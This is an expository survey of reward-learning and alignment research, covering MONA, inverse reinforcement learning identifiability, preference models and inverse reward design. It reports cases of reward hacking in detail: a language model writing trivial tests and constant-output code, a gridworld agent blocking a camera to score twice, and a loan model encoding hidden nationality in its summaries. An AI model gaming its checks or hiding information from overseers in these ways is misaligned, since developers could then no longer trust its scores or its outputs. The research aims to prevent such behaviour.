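TAMER's designers wanted a learner that ordinary people could teach. A later line of work uses the same rule to keep a very capable learner from finding plans that people can't judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in 2014, and Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives his definition. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rates actions, not results, so Arthur has no reason to pursue a result that Hugh doesn't foresee. One attraction, according to the essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, is that such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to.

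Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high return by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action that maximises

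r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

while a MONA learner picks the action that maximises

r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Both learners can carry out long plans. The ordinary learner finds them by trial and error, using the total reward, whereas the MONA learner carries out only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

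For this to work, the overseer has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out. She can still ask the agent to explain itself, commission research or consult a prediction market. This condition excludes step labels made from rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd's.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one of their experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for the problem, and another model scored these for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, less a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, with ten runs of each method. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the step in which the model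 wrote the tests, and MONA didn't.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and writing code that always returned the same answer. The MONA learner wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used to train both learners, but its code did better on tests that neither learner had written.

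Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues artificially created room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

A simpler experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. Farquhar and colleagues used the value of each state under the intended policy as the approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final results from their published data.

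| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. MONA can therefore remove the trick as well as keep a learner from discovering it. Letting an agent plan several steps ahead, in addition to using the approval, made it more likely to block the camera, but some planning helped when they added random errors to the approval.

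Real overseers can't give exact approval, so Heath replaced it with a model that learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the result to too little training. An agent that usually fails to finish the task has had little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

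### When the overseer looks at the outcome

Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows why the overseer mustn't rate results. A model read a loan application, wrote a summary that did not state the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary learner hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored nearly perfectly. The MONA learner scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

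The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval rating instead. The learner's summaries began to hint at nationality again, because a summary with the right tone led the copy to the rewarded decision.

This puts MONA at odds with Liang and colleagues, who had people rate a chatbot after learning how their purchases turned out. Farquhar and colleagues accept that late ratings are a remedy for single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. A shopping assistant that falsely claims two televisions have 8K resolution needs only one reply to win a high rating. Their proof has the same gap. It shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get. They still expect early ratings, combined with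 better tools for the overseer, to be safer for future systems than late ratings. The choice depends largely on how much the learner can alter the evidence. The outcome is a useful check on a shopping assistant because the assistant can't change a television's resolution, but an agent that can block the camera can make a bad outcome look good.

### The price of asking someone else to look ahead

Suppose someone adds a side passage at s0 that reaches the goal in two steps instead of three. Turning into it is worth 0.9, compared with 0.81 for the usual step forward. An ordinary learner would discover this by trying the passage. An overseer who doesn't know where it leads wouldn't approve of it, so a MONA learner would keep to the corridor. For the same reason, the MONA learner would avoid the passage if it led instead to a broken sensor that wrongly showed that the goal had been reached. Farquhar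 and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to find "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant.

The learner can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of each state under an expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert. An expert who flips a coin at every square to decide whether to step forward or stay has an expected return of about 0.61 from s0. A learner with accurate estimates of her expected return from each square would always step forward, for a return of 0.81. The learner can also work faster than she does, or explain a new strategy until she sees why it would succeed, since people often find a plan easier to judge than to invent.

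Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the loss of performance. In January 2025 they advised developers to monitor current systems for reward hacking rather than train them with MONA. They intended MONA for systems well beyond human ability, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They argue that in such cases a high score from a strategy nobody understands is poor evidence that the strategy is good.

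Another drawback is that the learner needs a lot of approval. Knox and Stone write that a trainer has to "micromanage" a fully short-sighted agent, since it can learn what to do in each state but not what the task is for. A reader of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, worried that an agent using a computer might take a trillion small actions, each needing a verdict, and could learn to impress the judges without getting anything done. The reply was that the overseer could judge bigger steps, perhaps a hundred clicks at a time, and see the screen straight after each one. If she wrongly approved of opening a restaurant's menu page, she could next approve of going back and booking a table. Bigger steps reduce the work but leave more room for cheating within each step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately.

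Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept an objection, which they trace to Richard Ngo, that a capable agent might have its own goals and choose an action now that commits its later selves to them. MONA doesn't reward this, but training could still produce such an agent. Each step of a harmful plan might also happen to look best to the overseer. They think a learner is much less likely to find such a plan by accident than by searching for it.

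The last drawback is that short-sighted robots adapt poorly when the setting changes. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water in the version without an ending, and blocked the shortest path two squares before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way within 100 steps. One of 14 with 0.9 and one of 12 with 1 also did, but none with lower discount factors did. The short-sighted robots had learned which way to move on each square, and those moves no longer got them to the water.

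An overseer who is still present can approve of the detour, just as Alice could approve of the pill when it became available. MONA assumes such an overseer, at least during training. A learner that has to find the detour by itself needs some idea of what the earlier approvals were for.

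## Separating goals from beliefs in people's choices

To work out what a person's earlier approvals were for, a learner must separate what she wants from what she believes each step will lead to. Some kinds of data don't allow this, however much the learner collects.

Suppose a learner watches a person walk through the corridor thousands of times and tries to infer her reward. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. Suppose also that she occasionally makes mistakes, serious ones less often than minor ones, and that the learner has seen enough to know exactly how often she takes each action on each square.

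Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that even this isn't enough. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

explains her behaviour perfectly. Here π(a | s) is how often she takes action a in state s, λ sets how prone she is to mistakes, and γ is the discount factor. The numbers v are the values she would assign to the states if this were her reward.

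In the corridor, the learner must infer nine rewards, one for each of three actions on each of three squares. Her action frequencies on each square add up to 1, so they provide only six independent numbers and leave three free, one for each square. If the learner sets all three to 0, it concludes that she considers only her next step and likes moving forward. If it sets them to the returns she actually expects, it concludes that she cares only about the goal. Both conclusions fit every walk she takes there, because the two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping.

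The wrong conclusion does no harm until the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain what happens when it does in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the learner has settled on each action's advantage as its reward, so that pressing "forward" earns 0 and pressing any other button loses a little. If an engineer then reverses the controls, a learner rewarded for reaching the goal would start pressing "back", but this one keeps pressing "forward" and ends up at s0. A trainer who adds shaping on purpose can recalculate it from the square the learner reaches, but this learner can't, because it has merged the shaping into its score for the button.

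### Which data leave which gaps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what a learner still couldn't know after seeing unlimited data of various kinds. In the table, "noisy" people make mistakes less often when the difference between the options is larger, as in the logistic formula.

| What the learner sees | What it still can't determine |
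|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisy person takes each action | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| The exact return of every whole episode | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy choices between whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
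| Noisy choices between clips of any length | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Error-free choices between clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which ones are positive, negative or zero |

These gaps rarely matter if the learner only has to act well in the environment where it learned, but they can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 0. The rewards might be 0 in both rooms, or 100 in one and −100 in the other. If someone then changes the action so that it always leads to the first room, the learner cannot predict the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on where a step leads. If the data don't determine how an action's reward is divided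 among its possible results, the average reward the learner expects from that action can be any value wherever the action's effects have changed.

If people choose between clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, their mistakes help the learner. The frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference in return is, while choices without mistakes would show only how the clips rank. But if people also consider where a clip ends, even unlimited data give the learner a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

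### Regret and the best policies

Knox and colleagues asked whether unlimited choices between clips of equal length determine which policies are best, a weaker requirement than determining the true reward. They proved that choices based on regret do. A clip has a regret of 0 if it contains only best actions, and more than 0 otherwise. The clips with zero regret therefore rank highest in people's choices, and together they contain every best action in every state. Any reward that reproduces the choices must also rank these clips highest, so it has the same best policies.

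One of three situations in which choices based on partial return can fail is when people make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, while a safe option pays 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. With either prize, people who choose by partial return prefer a clip of winning to the safe option and the safe option to a clip of losing, so the learner can't tell which action is better. People who choose by regret would prefer the gamble even in a clip where it loses, if the prize were 11.

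In principle, an observer could tell the two prizes apart from noisy choices. Under the logistic formula, people would wrongly choose the safe option over winning about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize were 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it were 9. A result that assumes unlimited data may therefore be of little use to someone with a few thousand choices.

Partial return also fails when some routes through a task are longer than others. As with estimated advantages, comparing equal-length clips can't reveal whether every reward is too high by the same constant, an error that can determine whether the learner ever finishes the task. The problem also appears with real people's choices. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added pairs of clips that help determine the constant, the learner that assumed partial return found near-optimal behaviour more often, for every set of choices and every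 amount of data tested.

The third failure is that one-step clips give no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues note that this affects the best-known uses of human preferences in language models.

Identifying the best policies still doesn't separate ends from means. A reward equal to the exact advantage has the same best policies as the true reward, so it passes Knox and colleagues' test even though it rewards the forward button for its own sake. The regret model also assumes that people know which behaviour is best, but people build AI systems partly to help with decisions where they don't know what is best.

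### Scoring a clip by its rewards and its prospects

Marklund and Van Roy keep the person's forecast in a separate term. If a clip passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on until s_T, its bootstrapped return is

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The logistic formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability of each choice. V is what the person expects from the final state onward, and this expectation can be wrong.

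Their opening example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so A has the higher partial return whatever the person thinks will happen next. But someone who believes the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while someone who believes the grid wraps round, so that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, will prefer A.

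Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around but the person thinks it does. A learner that interprets her choices as advantages, and assumes her information about the grid is as accurate as its own, can explain her preference for A only by inferring a large reward on the left. The same choices also fit the bootstrapped model, with a high V at the left edge and a reward only at the treasure. Once the learner has separated V from the reward, it can discard V and plan using its own, more accurate information about the grid.

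Whether a learning system can separate Alice's enjoyment of food from the value she places on her health depends on how the clips she compares end. Suppose she chooses between a week of vegetables and a week of ice cream with a pill, and expects to be equally healthy after either. The value of her health cancels, so her choice shows which food she enjoys more. If the two weeks had identical meals but left her in different health, her enjoyment of the food would cancel, and her choice would show what she thinks the difference in health is worth.

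In the corridor, for example, stepping forward from s1 and staying on s2 both end on s2, and each scores 0 + 1 = 1. A person who cares only about the goal will choose each clip half the time. If she also valued each forward step at an extra 0.5 for its own sake, she would choose the forward-step clip about 62% of the time. Comparing the forward step with staying on s1 would not distinguish these cases, because she would prefer the forward step in both.

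### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with two axioms about a person's preferences:

1. There is some reward function whose expected total, over the long run, determines which whole futures she prefers, including gambles between futures.
2. She has a single picture of how events continue after a clip. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the futures that this picture attaches to it. In her picture, the state where a clip ends has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs.

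From these they prove the Alignment Theorem, which has two parts. First, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all her preferences between clips. Second, in every such pair, r alone gives her preferences between whole futures. The learner doesn't need to know her picture of the future, and the picture doesn't have to be accurate.

The proof of the second part relies on clips that end in the same state. The most rewarding step gets a score of 1 and the least rewarding a score of 0. A third step is scored by comparing a long clip that repeats it with equally long clips that mix the best and worst steps in different proportions. If the person is indifferent between the repeated step and a mixture in which 30% of the steps are the best one, the third step scores 0.3. This fixes all the rewards except for their scale and a constant added to each, neither of which affects the person's preferences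 between endless futures.

These clips can contain any sequence of steps, even impossible ones, such as a robot jumping between opposite corners of a grid. A researcher who shows people only real recordings has fewer comparisons, and they may not be enough.

The starting states matter because of shaping. Suppose the learner adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step and subtracts Φ from every value. In a real recording, these changes cancel except for −Φ(s₀). If both clips start in the same state, their scores change by the same amount, so the choices can't rule out shaping. To rule it out with real recordings, some pairs have to start in different states. Even a learner with the bootstrapped model couldn't have found the reward from the one-step comparisons that Marklund and colleagues used to prove how conflation arises, because those choices depended only on value.

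### Two people with one goal

The learner fits r and V together, each as a table of numbers or the output of a neural network. Training adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary reward learning. A planner then uses only r.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both people expected the robot to make progress on 90% of its steps. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped round and so valued every corner highly. The simulated people chose between short random walks, and the researchers removed walks that ended in the same state to make the task harder.

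The learner recovered the same reward from both people, although they had made different choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a grid of 25 squares, and about eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people in the driving game.

Learning slowed when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. When values are large, the ending determines most choices, so the choices give little evidence about the rewards along the way. This is probably usual in long tasks, where a short clip contains little reward and much depends on what follows. Learning sped up again when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when the values were large.

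The experiment shows that the method can recover a reward despite mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't test whether this prevents harm. The goal corner has both the highest reward and the highest value, and the robot can stay there, so a learner that completely mistook value for reward would have gone there too.

### If people choose some other way

Marklund and Van Roy also considered what happens when the learner assumes one rule and people follow another. The last three rows of the table show whether the learner ends up with the right preferences after unlimited choices.

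| | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a clip | Sum of rewards | Sum of advantages | Sum of rewards plus value of the final state |
| Do the person's beliefs affect the score? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right if people choose by partial return? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right if people choose by cumulative advantage? | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
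| Right if people choose by bootstrapped return? | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model works with partial return because it can set every value V to 0. It can do the same with cumulative advantage (regret with the sign reversed) and treat the advantages as rewards. This is harmless if the person understands the environment. But if she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, her advantages include a bonus for walking into the left wall, and the learner will send the robot there.

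It matters whether people choose between clips by regret or by bootstrapped return, and the evidence that regret predicts their choices better than partial return doesn't show which one they use. In a game without chance, a clip's regret is the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return. The two rules therefore predict the same choices when both clips start in the same place, and can differ only when the clips start in different places.

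Marklund and Van Roy suggest that their model could cover both rules if it had an extra term for the starting state. But that term could also absorb the −Φ(s₀) that would otherwise reveal shaping. A shaped reward would then fit real recordings as well as the true reward does, wherever the recordings started, unless something else restricted the reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues restrict the learned reward to depend only on the current state. Shaping gives different rewards for stepping forward from s1 and for staying there, because the two actions lead to different squares. A reward with a single number for s1 can't do that. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour gives the right behaviour under any change to the effects of actions, provided the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment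 meets a technical condition. The condition holds, for example, if the learner can stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two systems against each other. A classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier scores a step from s to s′ by

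g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

When training succeeds in an environment without chance, g equals the true reward and h equals the value, each up to an added constant. The learner keeps g and discards h, just as Marklund and Van Roy's learner keeps r and discards V. Without the split into g and h, the classifier's score approaches the advantage, which encourages the learner to copy the expert's moves.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning rewards in one environment and using them to train new policies in another. One test changed the layout of a maze. Another trained a disabled version of a simulated four-legged robot, using a reward learned from the intact robot running forwards. The state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that didn't remove shaping failed. The demonstrations came from programs trained on the true reward, so they weren't affected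 by anyone's mistaken beliefs.

Later work found the method less reliable. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the tests with more complicated mazes and a robot whose legs were twice as long. The rewards transferred well when PPO trained the policy during reward learning, but with SAC, another common algorithm, the method could not remove all the shaping.

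Basing the reward only on states also excludes some ends. A person may object to a lie even if telling the truth would have led to the same outcome for everyone. A state-only reward can include her objection only if the engineers record the lie as part of the state.

### Watching people in more than one environment

A learner can also narrow the possibilities by observing the same person in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both. Behaviour under two different discount factors can also determine the reward up to a constant.

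Each of the two environments has one free value per state, so n states give 2n free numbers, but both sets of values must lead to the same reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward can be recovered up to an added constant exactly when the equations linking the two environments fix all but one of these numbers. No amount of expert behaviour can determine that constant.

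Alice's pill is a useful change of environment in this sense because it changes the link between vegetables and health. Repainting her kitchen would also change the environment, but it would leave that link the same, so the assistant would learn nothing from it.

Ideally, the learner would choose which changes to make. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a learner that can set the effects of every action can recover the reward as fully as theory allows in a small, logarithmic number of experiments. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one works nearly as well as the best possible selection. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to find a reward that carries over to new ones, and suggests combining this with settings where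 the person and the learner act together.

Discount factors are harder to use, since nobody can set how patient a person is. A learner could compare a patient person with an impatient one, but it would have to assume that they share the same ends and work out how patient each of them is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested this with simulated experts. In a toy environment with two experts, for every guess about their discount factors, there was a reward that explained their behaviour perfectly. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

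These results also assume that people understand the environments they act in. If Alice keeps eating vegetables after the pill comes out, she may love them or may not have heard of the pill. Marklund and Van Roy point out that clips have an advantage here because a person can see the outcome and judge whether it is what she wanted, whereas her actions show only what she hoped would work.

### Inconsistent forecasts and small errors

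Under the second axiom, a person uses the same picture of the future for every clip. But people may change their picture as they watch. Someone who sees a robot drive skilfully may expect it to keep driving skilfully, so the final state is worth more to her than it would be after clumsy driving. The model has only one value for that state, so the learner may record the difference as a reward for the skilful steps. The dog trainers judged the same step by what the dog had done before, which suggests that this happens. Marklund and Van Roy propose an extension in which people are uncertain about the environment and learn from the clips, but they leave it to future work.

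The axiom also requires a person's values to follow from her rewards. Someone who chooses purely by partial return violates it, because she acts as if every ending were worth 0 while still wanting the rewards that come later. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding an imaginary state and action to the model, and the theorem still holds for the real states and actions. This doesn't help with the skilful driver, because an ending must still be worth the same however the learner reached it.

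Another approach is to model the person's beliefs explicitly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows when feedback determines what a person wants, but it assumes the learner already knows everything about how she produces the feedback except the weights she gives to different features of an outcome. Marklund and Van Roy's learner has to estimate only one number per state to represent the person's beliefs, but their model assumes she sees the whole state. If she sees only part of it, a clip of behavior can look better to her than it is.

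People comparing whole episodes don't need to forecast what happens next, because each episode has ended. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such comparisons partly to avoid assuming the wrong model of people's choices, though a program supplied the choices in its experiments. According to Skalse and colleagues' results, comparing whole episodes still leaves some reward shaping undetermined, so the learned reward may fail if the environment changes.

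Even a good separation leaves some error, and Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult. In their three-state example, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an error of about 0.06 at the means is enough to trap the learner. In the simulated grid, it took 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't a prediction, but they give a sense of how accurate the learned reward might have to be.

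Language models present a more basic difficulty because the state is the whole text so far, which means two different answers to a prompt never end in the same state. If raters compare only answers to the same prompt, a learner can reproduce all their choices equally well by giving every step a reward of 0 and each finished text a suitable value, or by putting everything into the rewards. To use the bootstrapped model, researchers would have to treat some different texts as the same state, such as two conversations that leave the user with the same working program. Raters would also have to agree that nothing else about the endings mattered.

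## Inverse reward design: treating a stated reward as evidence

A learner often has to act before it has data that distinguish ends from means. Suppose a designer trains a robot on a race course whose only route to the finish passes a checkpoint. She sets a reward of 1 for passing the checkpoint and 5 for finishing, and the robot runs the course as she hoped. She may care about checkpoints, or she may have added the bonus only to guide the robot to the finish. Her reward fits both explanations, because every finished run on this course passes the checkpoint exactly once.

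Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the learner keep both explanations in play. Designers usually write a reward with particular training situations in mind and check that it works there. The learner should therefore treat the reward as evidence of which behaviour the designer wanted in those situations, and stay uncertain about situations she never considered. (The race course is an illustration, not one of the paper's experiments.)

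### From a written reward to a belief about the true one

A reward design problem has four parts: the true reward, the training environment, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and an agent model, which predicts how the agent will behave under each proxy. The designer tries to pick a proxy that leads to behaviour she values. She makes mistakes in this problem, whereas in the animal simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto the limits were in the learner.

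Inverse reward design (IRD) is the inverse of this problem. The learner knows the proxy, the training environment, the other proxies the designer could have written and the agent model. From these, it has to work out how probable each reward in a given set of candidates is to be the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a run by its features, such as the number of checkpoints passed, and calculate its reward as a weighted sum of them. Write w for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights and φ(w̃) for the average features of the agent's runs in training when it optimises the proxy. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

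P(w̃ | w) = exp(κ w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

The number κ sets how good the designer is at her job. At κ = 0 she picks proxies at random, and as κ grows she almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour. Z(w) is the sum of exp(κ w·φ(v)) over every proxy v she could have written, or an integral if the options are continuous. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the learner's belief after seeing the proxy:

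P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

On the race course, suppose that a third of the possible proxies make the robot run the whole course, a third make it stop at the checkpoint and a third leave it at the start. Let κ be 1. If checkpoints matter, a full run is worth 6 and stopping at the checkpoint is worth 1, so the designer picks a proxy that produces a full run 99.1% of the time. If only finishing matters, a full run is worth 5 and stopping early is worth 0, so the designer picks such a proxy 98.7% of the time. After seeing such a proxy, a learner that started with no preference between the two explanations assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%.

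If the learner didn't divide by Z, it would compare e⁶ with e⁵ and give "checkpoints matter" a probability of 73%, merely because more reward is available under that explanation.

Z is also the hard part to compute. A program has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, to find how the agent would behave under it, and then sum the results afresh for every candidate true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and sums their terms, plus a term for the candidate reward itself. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible runs in the training environment and raises that sum to the power κ. This amounts to treating the proxy's behaviour as κ demonstrations by the designer and inferring her reward from them.

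### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty over several possible rewards helps only if the learner plans sensibly with it. Suppose a new course lets the robot circle back and collect the checkpoint ten times, but doing so leaves no time to finish.

| | Loop past the checkpoint ten times | Pass it once and finish |
|---|---|---|
| If checkpoints matter | 10 | 6 |
| If only finishing matters | 0 | 5 |
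| Worst case | 0 | 5 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally will loop. One that maximises the average reward over its beliefs narrowly prefers finishing, which scores about 5.5 against 5.0 for looping. If there were time for twelve loops, it would loop too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning by the average is the same as planning with one average reward, so the uncertainty has no effect. Their planner draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and picks the run with the best worst case across that sample. It finishes the new course however many loops are possible.

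Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate is worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the value of the starting state, the reward for the average features seen in training, and a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best. Their planner also did better when it took the worst case separately at every step, because the robot then avoided a type of ground if even one sampled reward penalised it.

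### Lavaland

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target squares on which a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about, and the measure was the share of runs that touched it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that took the proxy literally with IRD robots using each approximation, under four conditions:

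- **Side effects.** The robot has a feature for lava, but training never shows what weight it should have.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava feature, only 50 numbers per square. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar ground.
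- **Classifier.** The designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and rewards the labels.

Like the race course, the reward-hacking condition separates two things that went together in training. A robot whose proxy relied on the fooled sensor headed for the lava, while the IRD robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. IRD robots also avoided lava much more reliably than the literal robot in the side-effects and raw-observation conditions. All the robots did worse with the classifier, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot considered its reward.

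No person designed a reward in these tests. The researchers also chose their planner by trying several versions on the side-effects and reward-hacking features, so the results in those conditions may somewhat overstate its performance.

### Asking the designer for more

Caution keeps the robot from looping but doesn't reveal whether checkpoints matter. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the learner asks the user questions to find out what she wants. In one example, a customer tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The learner then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

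The same kind of question works on the original race course. The learner can ask the designer to choose between a reward that makes the robot stop at the checkpoint and one that leaves it at the start. If only finishing matters, she has no reason to prefer either. If she picks the checkpoint, the probability that checkpoints matter rises from 50% to about 59%, and more answers would shift it further.

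Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight booking and a navigation task, each with 20 features. Asking the designer for the best of all 10,000 possible rewards taught the learner more at first. But after as few as five questions, asking the designer to pick from small random sets led to better choices in new environments, because the designer had to compare second-rate behaviours. The results improved further when questions were chosen for how much they were expected to reveal. The method still can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as lava.

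Designers can also provide evidence by writing a different reward for each training environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, multiply the likelihoods of these rewards to infer a common one. For example, if the checkpoint on a second course lay off the route, a designer who cared only about finishing would write a reward that sends the robot straight past it. That reward would be evidence that only finishing matters to her, even though her two rewards seem to contradict each other.

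Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated this approach much easier. On the grid task, treating the single reward as evidence also improved its results, but separate rewards still did better.

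Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies measured how well people turn a known wish into numbers, not how well they work out what they want. The advantage also depended on how many of the five relevant features each environment contained. It was clearest with three or four, while the methods performed about equally well with two or all five.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the learner choose the environments, looking for ones where a new reward from the designer would most reduce its uncertainty. For the race robot, that could be the course with the loop, because the two explanations recommend different behaviour there. Fourteen robotics experts used the method to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The resulting cars broke fewer driving rules in new situations than cars whose rewards the experts designed using randomly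 chosen environments or the most crowded ones. The method can expose a forgotten feature, but only if the test environments include that feature.

### Learned rewards and language models

The argument also applies to learned rewards. A reward model learns from judgements of a particular range of behaviour, and its scores are trustworthy mainly within that range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. They then penalise the learner for reaching states that the base policy rarely reaches. A robot circling a checkpoint would incur this penalty if the base policy always drove on.

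In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base model had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while optimising it with the usual penalty for drifting from the base model raised it to 16.81. Their recommended penalty raised it to 16.94, but the 0.13 improvement over the usual penalty is smaller than the variation between runs with the usual penalty.

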